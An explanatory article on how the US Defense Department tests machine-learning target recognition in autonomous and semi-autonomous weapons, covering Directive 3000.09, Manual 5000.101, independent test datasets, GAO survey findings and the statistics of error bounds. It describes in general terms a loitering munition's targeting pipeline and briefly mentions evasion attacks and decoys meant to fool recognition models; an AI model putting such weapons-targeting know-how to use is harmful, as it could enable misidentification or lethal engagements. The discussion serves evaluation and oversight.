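# Operational testing of machine-learning components in autonomous weapons: why one test dataset is not enough

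## What must operational testing show about a weapon that recognises targets by machine learning?

In operational testing, a military tries out a complete weapon system in conditions close to combat, with the kind of people who will use it, to judge whether it can do its job. This usually happens late, after engineers have tested the parts. For most of its history, operational testing covered aircraft, missiles, radars and the software that ran them, and somebody had written down beforehand what each part should do. Some newer weapons use a machine-learning model to pick out vehicles or people in the sensor data. Nobody specified the model in that way; it learned to do this from labelled examples.

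The developer of a target-recognition model normally measures the share of objects it identifies correctly in images kept back from training. How well that measure predicts the weapon's performance in use is already a practical question. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of ten Pentagon AI projects whose tasks include identifying battlefield targets automatically. The ten are among more than 300 under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

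### Who selects the target

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) separates weapons by who selects the target. Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can select targets and attack them with no more help from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, as long as they can proceed without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but it may still find and track potential targets, choose when to fire and steer through the last seconds of flight by itself.

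The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that these definitions depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is. It also notes that international forums have no agreed definition. The wording of the US definition may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. No new edition had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language article that relays reporting by the Washington Post.

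For testing, it matters a lot what the operator has selected. Under the directive's definition, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if the operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of target, or a model of tank, does not count as such a group. So when an operator sends a weapon to attack any tank of a given model in a valley, the weapon rather than the operator selects the target in the directive's sense, and it relies on its own recognition to do so.

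The boundary can be unclear in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a tank formation which reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. According to the article, the directive is unclear on whether the drones may then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Whatever the legal answer, the recognition software selects the targets once that search begins.

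A weapon can be autonomous without machine learning. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack radar emitters, which arguably made it autonomous. It did not need machine learning to recognise them, because engineers can describe a radar's signal in advance. Using machine learning also does not make a weapon autonomous. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each engagement. The V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive into), reportedly combines learned recognition with full autonomy. Testing a semi-autonomous weapon poses much the same problem as testing an autonomous one with the same recognition software, because an operator who works from a screen of flagged objects is unlikely to select a tank that the software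 failed to flag.

### One frame, from sensor to engagement

Take a loitering munition with an infrared camera, sent to find tanks inside a marked area. Designs differ, and some merge steps, but a typical one processes a frame like this:

1. Sensor: the camera delivers a frame, which is a grid of brightness values, perhaps thirty times a second, together with the time and the drone's position.
2. Detection: a neural network marks the regions of the frame that probably contain an object, and gives each region a box and a score. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold.
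3. Classification: the same network, or a second one, scores each box against a list of classes. One box might get 0.81 for tank, 0.12 for truck, and the remainder spread over everything else.
4. Tracking: software links boxes in successive frames that appear to belong to one object, and keeps a running record of its position, speed and class. This record is a track.
5. Target selection: written rules, or another learned model, go through the tracks. A track might qualify if its class has been "tank" for long enough, if it lies inside the marked area, and if no civilian vehicle is within a set distance. The qualifying tracks then get a ranking.
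6. Engagement or abort: the drone dives on the top-ranked track and goes on checking. If the track drops out or its tank score falls too far, the drone breaks off.

The perception component consists of detection, classification and tracking. The targeting component selects targets, and in this design the only information it receives about the scene is the list of tracks.

A classifier's errors can carry through to target selection. Suppose the classifier labels a tractor with a raised loader as a tank. Tracking offers some protection, because a single bad frame among good ones will not change the record much. If the classifier were wrong in one frame out of ten and its errors were independent, it would get five frames in a row wrong once in 100,000 times. But the errors are not independent. The tractor has the same outline and the same hot engine in all five frames, seen from nearly the same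 angle, so a network that gets the first one wrong will probably get the others wrong too. The track then reaches target selection with a long, consistent record of being labelled a tank, and the selection code can choose the tractor even if it works exactly as its programmer intended.

If the detector misses a tank under a camouflage net in every frame, no later step can recover it, and the drone flies on. The tracker can bridge a gap of only a few frames, and only for an object it already follows. A missed detection can also cause an attack that should not happen. If a bus stands next to the tank and the detector misses the bus, the rule about civilian vehicles will not stop the attack. When a tank and a truck pass close to each other, the tracker may also swap them and attach the confirmed tank's record to the truck.

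The two serious errors at the end of the chain are missing a target and engaging the wrong object. The second falls under what the Department of Defense terms an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. A weapon that never fired would have no unintended engagements, but it would not satisfy the directive, under which minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives". Raising the detection threshold, or the score that a track needs to qualify as a tank, will usually lead to fewer wrong engagements but more missed targets. Testers therefore have to count both errors, and someone with authority has to decide how much of one to accept to avoid the other.

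### A component without a written specification

Some of the software in that chain is ordinary code, such as the check that a track lies inside the marked area. This check can be specified in one sentence, from which a tester can work out the right answer for any position. The tester can try points a metre either side of the boundary, and if the check fails, a programmer can find the faulty line.

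A machine-learning system learns to recognise a tank from examples rather than from a written rule. Developers assemble thousands of labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, until the outputs mostly match the labels. Those weights, often millions of them, are the rule. Reading them does not readily show whether the rule relies on the gun barrel, the running gear, or the mud that happened to surround the tanks in the training images.

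Developers can write a requirement for the model's results, such as that it must find 90 per cent of tanks at two kilometres in daylight. This sets how often the model should be right, but it doesn't define what counts as a tank when the vehicle is half burnt out, draped in a net, or seen from directly above in snow. Labellers decide such cases one image at a time, and testers have to infer the right answer for any image that nobody has labelled.

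The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written by an expert committee for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), calls it "a certainty" that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. The report gives the example of a model that mislabels an object because nothing like it appeared in training, with the label then used in a targeting decision. "Certainty" is a strong word, but it seems fair for a weapon, because the enemy has every reason to create such conditions on purpose.

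### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing helps engineers design the system and checks that it meets its technical specifications. It covers components, subsystems and how hardware and software fit together. Operational testing measures whether the system can accomplish a mission when representative personnel use it in its planned environment. The Air Force has traditionally run these as separate phases for aircraft, and a system that fails the operational phase goes back to the developmental one. The National Academies committee concluded that this clean separation does not work for AI, because models need retraining and retesting as conditions change. Even if the phases merge, testers still need to assess both technical compliance and mission performance, because a system can meet its specifications and still fail its mission.

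The US Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) defines operational effectiveness as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions in contested, congested and constrained environments, taking survivability and lethality into account. Operational testers therefore judge the soldiers, their equipment and the weapon together. A recognition model that found every tank would not make the unit effective if the crew could not set up the mission in time, or if jamming kept the drone from reliably determining its own position and therefore which tanks were inside the marked area.

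Operational suitability is the degree to which the military can put the system into field use and keep it there satisfactorily. It includes reliability, maintainability, safety, training and the interface with the operator. Learned components raise some unfamiliar problems in these areas. For example, if a maintainer replaces a broken camera with another of the same type, the new one may produce slightly different images, and somebody has to know whether the network still performs adequately on them.

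Under the same instruction, the relevant conditions are those the unit expects in real operations, including terrain, vegetation, climate and opposing forces, plus critical and stressing conditions. A system's operational space is the whole range of conditions in which it may be used, including what the enemy may do. A score on a set of images is developmental evidence about one component, but operational testers want to know how the complete system performs across that space.

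### What a score on a dataset measures

Machine-learning developers commonly divide their labelled data into three parts. Training data are the examples from which the training procedure sets the model's weights. Developers use separate validation data to compare versions of the model, pick thresholds and decide when to stop training. (In defence testing, by contrast, validating a simulation means finding out how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use.) They set test data aside until the end and use them to calculate the score they report. They need this third part because choosing the version with the best validation score tends to favour versions that happened to do well on the validation images.

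Developers very often create all three parts by splitting one collection at random. The test images are then new to the model, but they come from the same cameras and places, and often the same afternoons, as the training images. Testers can ask for more, most importantly an independent test dataset that they withhold entirely from the developer and that shares no examples with the developer's data.

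The usual scores are simple ratios of counts. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 objects, of which 100 are tanks, and the model's outputs fall out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Model output "tank" | Model output "not a tank" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Something else | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct, which here is (80 + 860) / 1,000, or 94 per cent. Precision is the share of "tank" outputs that are tanks, which is 80 / 120, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of real tanks that the model found, which is 80 / 100, or 80 per cent. Low recall means that the model misses targets, while low precision means that many of the objects it passes on as tanks are something else. The weapon may wrongly engage some of those objects if no later step catches the error.

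Accuracy is the least useful of the three figures here, although it sounds the most impressive. A model that always answered "not a tank" would score 90 per cent accuracy on this test set but have a recall of zero, and a weapon that relied on it would never fire.

Precision depends on how common tanks are. If the same model is used in a district where only 10 of 1,000 objects are tanks, and it still finds 80 per cent of tanks and mislabels 40 in every 900 other objects, it will find 8 tanks and label 44 other objects as tanks. Precision falls from 67 per cent to 15 per cent, even though the model has not changed and the images could be just as clear as before. Accuracy rises slightly, to 95.4 per cent.

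A model's score of 94 per cent on a test set of 1,000 objects is not enough for a commander to conclude that the weapon will perform acceptably across its operational space. The objects would have to resemble what the weapon will meet, in the right proportions, and include the enemy's decoys and camouflage. Testers would have to understand how errors on single images affect tracking and target selection. Someone would also have to decide how many missed tanks and how many struck tractors are acceptable for the mission, and 94 per cent accuracy is compatible with very different numbers of each.

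## What does US defence guidance ask of test data, and is it followed?

The US Department of Defense does not accept a developer's test score as sufficient evidence about a weapon that recognises its own targets. Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and requires realistic testing of both, but sets no rules for datasets. Those rules are in Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024 and governs how the armed services carry out operational testing of systems that contain AI. The department's guidebook on developmental testing, published in February 2025, is advisory rather than binding.

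### Four types of dataset

The manual sorts data by purpose and by who may see it. It keeps the usual division into training, validation and test data but adds a few rules. Training datasets can contain real data, synthetic data or both, and nobody may use them to evaluate operational performance. Validation datasets come from the same population as the training data, and test datasets may too. Developers and testers share the test datasets so that both evaluate the model in the same way.

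The manual adds an independent test dataset, which testers withhold from the developer and which shares no instances with the other datasets. The department wants testers to base it on existing scenarios, such as those defence planners use, make it operationally representative, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It should resemble the developer's training data, but it also has to include new examples from outside that distribution, to show whether the model copes when conditions change. If the developer trained a drone's model on summer images from two test ranges, more summer images of similar ground would be in-distribution. Images of tanks in snow, or under a type of net the developer never photographed, would be out-of-distribution, and a random split of the developer's own collection could not supply them.

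The definition leaves two gaps, however. The condition "no common instance" is narrow, because neighbouring frames from a camera that takes thirty a second are separate instances but show almost the same picture. Testers who want independent data would have to keep whole flights, places and days apart, which the manual does not tell them to do. The manual also sets no minimum share of out-of-distribution examples, and the share can change the score a lot. Suppose a model is right on 95 per cent of familiar images and 50 per cent of unfamiliar ones (the numbers are invented). It scores 90.5 per cent on a dataset of 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar images, but 72.5 per cent on a dataset with 500 of each. The total score alone does not show the model's accuracy on unfamiliar images, which is the figure that matters most for use in new conditions.

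The program manager must work with the test organisations to set up a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the independent test datasets. The glossary does not define this term, so the agent could presumably be a government laboratory, a contractor or another office. The program manager is also responsible for cost and schedule, and so has some interest in a test that goes smoothly. Involving the test organisations in setting up the agent offers some protection against this.

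Program managers must give testers access to the developer's training data, its metadata and the model's technical specifications, although the developer does not see the test data. Testers need this access to check that no image appears in both the training and test data, and to work out which conditions are new to the model. Under the manual, test organisations work with the program manager to write this access into contracts. If the department bought a finished drone from a company that treated its training images as a trade secret, testers might be unable to tell which conditions were out-of-distribution for the drone's model.

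The guidance does not consistently distinguish independent test datasets from ordinary ones. Developers and testers share the ordinary test datasets, but a later paragraph requires test organisations to withhold "the test datasets" for independent testing, which presumably means the independent ones. Another paragraph requires only that independent testing include test datasets "not used for training". An image that the developer had used to choose a detection threshold would meet that condition, but not the full definition of an independent test dataset.

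### What is mandatory and what is optional

How much the manual demands depends on small words. "Must" is an order, and so, apparently, is "will". "Should" is a recommendation and "may" gives permission. For test data and the tests that use it, the main provisions are these:

| Provision | Word used |
|---|---|
| Withhold test datasets from the developer for independent testing | must |
| Set up a trusted agent for the test datasets | must |
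| Describe how testers will develop and maintain the independent test dataset | must |
| Put data cards and model cards in the test strategy | must |
| Define criteria for an adequate test | must |
| Test the model as part of the complete system | must |
| Gather evidence on performance across the full operational space | must |
| Include out-of-distribution examples in the independent test dataset | will |
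| Make training, validation and test datasets operationally representative | should |
| Set out the growth of the test dataset in planning documents | should |
| Enlarge the independent test dataset over time | may |
| Track the standalone model's performance under adversarial attack | may |

Surprisingly, the manual does not require the test dataset to grow. It lists an independent test dataset that becomes more comprehensive over time among the things that testing of the AI model "may include". A test strategy must describe how the dataset will be maintained, but a programme could apparently comply with a plan to keep the same images for years.

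Such a dataset would lose value even if nobody tampered with it. If the drone misses most tanks under a new camouflage net, the developer will want to see the failures to fix them, and once the tester hands over those images, they are no longer independent test data. The tester then needs new images to find out whether the next version has learned to recognise tanks under that net or only learned those particular images. The enemy will also bring in nets that did not exist when testers assembled the dataset.

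The same passage calls for the growing dataset to cover relevant parts of the operational space "with statistical significance". The phrase is odd because statistical significance describes the result of a comparison, not the contents of a dataset. It probably means that the dataset should include enough examples of each condition to support a conclusion about it. The passage gives no number, and the right number would depend on how rare and how serious the errors are.

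Other provisions do more to prevent a programme from relying on a single score. Testers must examine how the model interacts with the other components and with its human operators, and the consequences of its errors. They must run it on the planned hardware and software, or in another operational or simulated environment, and consider the effects of compressing the model as part of this work. A developer may train a large network on a powerful computer and then shrink it to fit the drone's processor, and a score for the large version does not strictly apply to the small one. In live fire testing, which examines survivability and lethality, testers must also include attacks on the AI itself, such as evasion, in which an enemy presents the model with inputs that it will get wrong.

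A data card records where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what it is for. For tank images, a useful card would give the cameras, when and where the images were taken, and the rule that labellers followed for burnt-out vehicles. A tester might then discover that every snow image came from one afternoon. Test plans must also relate the training and validation data to the test data, for example by comparing their sources and the expected conditions they cover. This documentation helps only with conditions that somebody thought to write down. If nobody noted whether the engines were running, a tester will not learn from the card that every tank in the infrared images was hot.

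### When a test dataset is adequate

Test organisations must define criteria for an adequate operational test, and the manual gives two metrics as examples. They remain free to choose others.

One metric measures the diversity of the test dataset by how much it differs from the training dataset. If nearly every test image closely resembles a training image, a high test score is weak evidence of how the model will perform in unfamiliar scenes. A tester could compute the metric by using a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then measuring how far each test image is from the nearest training image. But dissimilarity alone can mislead. For a weapon meant for northern forests, adding pictures of tanks in a desert would raise the test dataset's measured diversity without making it a better test.

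The other metric compares feature interactions, meaning characteristics that occur together, in the dataset with those in the operational environment. For example, snow, a camouflage net and a view from directly above can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. A dataset with plain tanks, tanks in snow, tanks under nets and tanks from above, but no image with more than one of these conditions, would include every condition but only four of the eight combinations. The missing combinations are not unusual, because crews put white nets over their tanks when it snows, and a drone may well approach from above.

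To use this metric, testers first need to list the conditions and combinations that matter where the weapon will fight. If they leave out smoke, a dataset with no smoky images can still get a perfect score. The metric measures only what the dataset contains, and the model can fail every time on a combination that is included, so testers also have to check the model's results.

The manual gives no threshold for either metric, so a strict test organisation could demand many examples of every plausible combination, while a lenient one could set a criterion that its existing data already meets. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's operational test office, reviews and approves plans for programmes on an oversight list. Other programmes depend more on the judgement of their own service's testers.

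The manual's instructions for carrying out tests require more than either metric. Test organisations must define the operational space, collect evidence, and develop a rationale for the system's performance "across the full space". A single score from a single dataset could hardly serve as that rationale. At a minimum, testers would have to say which parts of the space the data represent, report how the system did in each, and give reasons to believe it would work in the parts they did not test.

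### The methods it names, and the models it leaves out

The manual tells testers to draw on recent advances in science and technology, and gives combinatorial testing as an example. Its glossary describes this as a way to systematically test all possible interactions of a system's input parameters. In practice, testers usually cover only the combinations of every two conditions (pairwise testing), or of some larger number that they choose (n-way testing). The manual does not use the terms "pairwise", "n-way" or "replay". It does promote simulation to help replicate particular test scenarios, but this is different from replay, which feeds the software a recording of a real flight. The manual allows programmes to use pairwise configurations or replay, but does not require either.

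The guidance concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because procedures for testing such models are the most mature. Tank detectors are usually trained this way. The guidance does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the best result, or to generative AI. The department intends to extend it to those techniques when test procedures for them mature.

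The gap could matter for weapons, because the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the applications of reinforcement learning. Suppose a drone recognises tanks with a supervised model and chooses which one to attack with a model trained by reinforcement learning. The manual's dataset rules would cover the recognition model but apparently not the model that chooses the target. The directive on autonomous weapons would still apply to the whole drone, because it makes no exception for any training technique.

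### What the directive on autonomous weapons requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets testing requirements for the weapon as a whole. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must undergo rigorous hardware and software checks, followed by realistic developmental and operational testing. These requirements apply however the department buys the weapon, and whether or not the Pentagon's central test offices oversee it.

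The tests have to give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers can put decoys and camouflage into a dataset, but an adaptive adversary changes its behaviour after seeing what the weapon does. If the drone attacks anything with a hot engine and a long barrel, the enemy can put stoves and pipes in a field, then try something else once the developers have dealt with the stoves. A fixed dataset contains the countermeasures known when it was collected. To test the weapon against the enemy's next move, testers need people who play the enemy and are allowed to respond to what they see the weapon do.

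The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request more input from the operator. The example drone's boundary check could meet part of this requirement, but a set of labelled images would not show whether the drone breaks off in time when it can no longer determine its position or track its target.

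Paul Scharre, an analyst who led the group that drafted the directive's first edition in 2012, has pointed out that testing was then supposed to "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated, and that the 2023 edition replaced this with "provide sufficient confidence". The new wording is weaker but more realistic, since no finite set of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave in every battle. However, the directive's section on testing still opens with a statement that its measures are there "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

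More seriously, the directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient. Before development of an autonomous weapon begins, senior officials must verify that plans exist to test it to a standard that fits the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A drone that might hit a bus therefore needs better test evidence than one that can hit only missiles over the sea. The directive also makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it sets none itself.

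That senior review takes place before formal development and again before the military fields the weapon. Most autonomous weapons need it, but the exceptions include some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles or drones. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need it. An approved weapon must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures become substantially different from those the officials approved. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the directive gives no such waiver for testing.

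#### Testing after a change

Any change made to the weapon after the first operational test must undergo appropriate testing to check that it has not degraded critical safety features. Under the directive, testers should use automated tools whenever feasible and look for new operating states, which are variables that describe the status of the system. If a change alters how the weapon moves between states, the complete system may need a new operational test.

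These rules fit ordinary control software better than they fit a learned model. The drone might have states for searching, tracking, attacking and breaking off. Retraining its classifier on new images could change which objects send the drone from tracking to attacking without changing the four states or the permitted moves between them. A tester who looked only for new states could miss this. The general duty to test any change covers retraining, but someone has to decide what testing is "appropriate" for a new set of weights.

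The directive also requires testing to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new input data to correct unintended behaviour. Each correction produces a new, untested model. Even training on unchanged data can give a different result each time, which Manual 5000.101 tells testers to take into account. A test score therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested.

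The services must also monitor a weapon in use for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. Under the manual, program managers must set criteria that trigger new operational tests, and testers must make it possible to detect drift in the incoming data promptly.

The directive may soon change. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, ordered a revision by 3 September, 90 days later. No new edition had appeared by the end of that month. Until one does, the 2023 requirements remain the published policy.

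### A warning from the developmental testers

The Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 is for government teams that test AI during development. A companion volume, which the department published that September, covers autonomy. The February guidebook explains why a sensible sample of conditions can still miss a model's worst failures, a problem that the operational manual hardly discusses.

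Testers of physical systems often test under a few conditions and estimate performance between them, which works if performance changes smoothly. Suppose a sensor finds 92 per cent of tanks at one kilometre and 88 per cent at two. An engineer would expect about 90 per cent at one and a half. But if the sensor uses a learned model, it might find only 60 per cent there, perhaps because the tanks in its training images nearly always looked larger or smaller than they do at that distance. According to the guidebook, statistical methods that assume smooth behaviour tend to make machine-learning systems look more predictable than they are.

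The guidebook compares this with an aircraft near the speed of sound. The aircraft's performance changes abruptly there, but physicists know where to expect the change, so testers can prepare. For most learned models, no theory predicts where such changes will occur. They may be scattered throughout the range of conditions rather than at its edges. Tiny differences in the input can also make a test hard to repeat.

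The guidebook therefore recommends that testers measure average and worst-case performance separately, possibly by different methods. Designed experiments can measure average performance. For the worst case, the guidebook suggests a search in which testers use each result to choose the next input and so close in on a failure. Automated tools for this search need a simulated environment that the department has formally accepted for that purpose. Mathematical proofs can also sometimes establish an upper limit on a model's errors.

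The guidebook groups covering arrays, the compact tables that testers use to include every combination of a few conditions, with other standard statistical techniques that "may not be sufficient" to model the range of a system's behaviour. This is consistent with the operational manual, which names combinatorial testing as one useful method among several. But a programme that cited that mention as proof that its test was adequate would be ignoring the department's own warning.

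### What is known about practice

The fullest recent evidence on what projects do comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Its *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines the slightly different question of whether the department follows its policy on "Responsible AI". A May 2021 memorandum set out six tenets for that policy, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring, among other things.

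GAO surveyed one official from each of the ten projects. According to KJZZ, most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.

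The last figure is easy to misread, because a team that has found risks may have tested its system more thoroughly than one that has found none. The answers on monitoring are more worrying because models do encounter new conditions, though they would be less of a concern if the projects in question are at an early stage. The sample is small, and not all ten projects are weapons.

These results do not show how many projects have an independent test dataset, how many withhold one from their developers, or what the datasets contain. The tenets come from a memorandum, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished this from a department instruction. A project could fall short of the tenets and still follow the manual on test data, or the reverse. The survey therefore gives reason to doubt that guidance is reliably followed, but it does not show whether programmes follow the manual.

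The department also lacks people to help them. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. Two months later, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council where the services discuss such work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told the Government Accountability Office that more collaboration could have helped to solve problems they had in that period.

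The division sits under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who is responsible under Manual 5000.101 for guidance and best practices on testing AI. Officials told GAO that the division's task includes building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. Its staff shortage is therefore relevant to testing, but a different office oversees operational tests. That office also lost staff to cuts in 2025, which left fewer people to review the plans of programmes on the oversight list. Neither shortage is proof that any particular test was poor.

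The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing, but KJZZ reported that it had not carried them out by 22 October. Officials had earlier told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being reorganised.

### Speed and testing

The department's leaders have put speed first. According to GAO, the department's AI strategy of January 2026 sets new development timelines and calls for a wartime footing. In a speech that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called staffing and committee cycles that last months and years unacceptable. He argued that for national security the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reports.

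There is a reasonable case for using weapons early. Soldiers who wait for a better weapon have to fight with their existing ones, which also miss targets and kill bystanders. A two-year test may end up measuring performance against decoys that the enemy has stopped using. Early use could also supply recordings from real operations, which no test range can fully imitate. The manual reflects part of this argument, since it requires operational testing to keep pace with the model's development.

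But combat recordings are hard to use as test data because the correct answers are often unknown. When a drone destroys an object, there may be nobody who can check whether it was a tank or a tractor. If the drone flies past a hidden tank without detecting it, the recording will usually contain nothing to mark the error. Testers on a range can identify both kinds of error because they know where they put the tanks.

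The argument for speed is also weaker against testing on an independent dataset than against live trials. Live trials with troops and an opposing force take a long time to arrange, but once testers have built an independent dataset, they can run each new version of a model on it in hours. Most of the delay comes from collecting and labelling the images, and that work can go on while the developer builds the weapon.

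Reusing old results is another way to save time. A September 2026 memorandum tells the officials who approve counter-drone weapons to reuse earlier test data. This is sensible in principle, and the manual likewise tells test organisations to make the most of all relevant data, including the contractor's. But whether an earlier result is relevant depends on what has changed since. Recordings from an old trial stay useful because testers can run a new model on them, but the old model's score does not apply to the new model. Neither the recordings nor the old score shows how the weapon would cope with a drone that did not exist at the time of the trial.

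Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, objected to the broader push in a letter of 21 September 2026, concerned that the department might be adopting AI faster than it can govern it, Military Times reports. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the same outlet that responsible AI and operationally effective AI should be treated as the same thing. On that view, testing helps make a weapon usable, because commanders can rely on a weapon only if they know under what conditions it fails. GAO similarly argues that proper staffing for responsible AI would help the department adopt AI faster.

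## How much can a score on one dataset prove?

Even a fully staffed test office would have to judge how much a good score proves. In an idealised case, a score supports an exact statement about the model's error rate. Real test data fall short of that case in several ways, and simple arithmetic shows how much most of these shortcomings matter.

### The best case

Suppose testers draw objects independently and at random from the conditions in which the drone will fight. They know the right answer for every object, and they test one finished model once. Let p be the unknown share of such objects that the model gets wrong. The chance that it gets one object right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n in a row right is (1 − p)^n.

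If a model makes no errors in n trials, testers can calculate the highest failure rate, p, that is still plausible. The usual cut-off is a 5 per cent chance of an error-free run, which gives (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For p = 0.01, n is just over 298, so 299 error-free trials support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the model fails at most 1 per cent of the time. A claim of at most 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 error-free trials. As a rule of thumb, n error-free trials support a limit of about 3/n.

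The 95 per cent confidence figure means that a model with a failure rate above 1 per cent would pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that a model which has passed has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how many of the models developers submit are bad.

Good models can also fail this test. A model that makes an error on one in 1,000 objects has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one error in 299 trials. Testers who want to allow one error need 473 trials to support the same claim, and they have to decide this in advance. If they planned 299 trials and added more whenever an error occurred, bad models would get an extra chance to pass.

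Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is acceptable depends on how many objects the drone classifies. If it classifies 200 objects on a flight and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 87 per cent. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is still 18 per cent.

### Frames from the same flight

Suppose testers fly a drone past tanks 100 times and keep 100 frames from each pass, for a total of 10,000. The frames from one pass show the same tank in the same light, so the model will tend to get them all right or all wrong.

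Statisticians express this tendency as a correlation, r. It is 0 if the model's results on two frames from one pass are no more alike than its results on frames from different passes. It is 1 if the model gets either every frame in a pass right or every frame wrong. Dividing the number of frames by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of frames per pass, gives the number of independent frames that would carry the same information:

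| Correlation within a pass | Design effect | Effective number of frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 917 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 198 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

If the model scores 90 per cent, 10,000 independent frames would give a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points either way. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin is about 4.2 points.

Keeping more frames from each pass hardly helps. At the same correlation, 1,000 frames per pass would raise the effective number from 198 to just under 200. Flying 200 passes and keeping 50 frames from each would raise it to 392, with the same 10,000 frames to label.

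When the model makes no errors, testers cannot estimate the correlation between frames from their results, so a cautious tester would count each pass as one trial. After a hundred passes without an error, that tester could claim that the model makes an error in at most 3 per cent of passes. A tester who treated the 10,000 frames as independent would claim that it makes errors in at most 0.03 per cent of frames. Even the cautious claim is too strong if the testers used the same four tanks for every pass.

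### What an average hides

An overall score can stay high even when a model does badly in one condition. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, and 200 of them show tanks under a new camouflage net. A model that is right on 99 per cent of the other 9,800 images and 40 per cent of those with nets would have an overall accuracy of 97.8 per cent. It would make 98 errors on the ordinary images and 120 on the images with nets.

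Testers can report each condition separately, but each needs enough images. If nets appear in 2 per cent of a 1,000-image dataset, only 20 images test that condition. A model that got all 20 right could still, at 95 per cent confidence, have a failure rate of nearly 14 per cent under nets. To show at the same confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent in each of ten conditions, testers would need 299 trials without a failure in each, or 2,990 in total.

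Averaging over classes can also hide poor performance on one of them. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing describes two ways to combine recall across several classes. Micro-averaging pools all the objects, so the common classes dominate, while macro-averaging gives each class equal weight. Suppose a dataset contains 950 trucks and 50 tanks, and the model recognises 96 per cent of the trucks and 40 per cent of the tanks. Micro-averaged recall is 93.2 per cent and macro-averaged recall is 68 per cent, but a commander looking for tanks needs the 40 per cent figure for that class.

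Relying on the average can also lead a programme to choose the wrong model. Developers can adjust training to reduce a model's worst errors, though this usually makes its average performance worse. This might be worthwhile for a model that estimates the distance to a target, where one error of a kilometre could matter more than many errors of ten metres. But a programme that ranked models by average error would tend to reject the one with the smaller worst errors.

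### Rare targets

The mix of objects also affects precision, which falls as targets become rarer. Suppose a model has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, so it labels one in a hundred non-targets as a target. If half the objects in a test set are targets, its precision is 99 per cent. If only one object in a thousand is a target, then among 100,000 objects the model will find 95 of the 100 targets and raise 999 false alarms, so its precision is about 9 per cent.

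To reach 90 per cent precision in that setting with the same recall, the model would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 9,500. Even if the model raised no false alarms during testing, testers would need more than 28,000 independent non-targets to demonstrate a rate that low.

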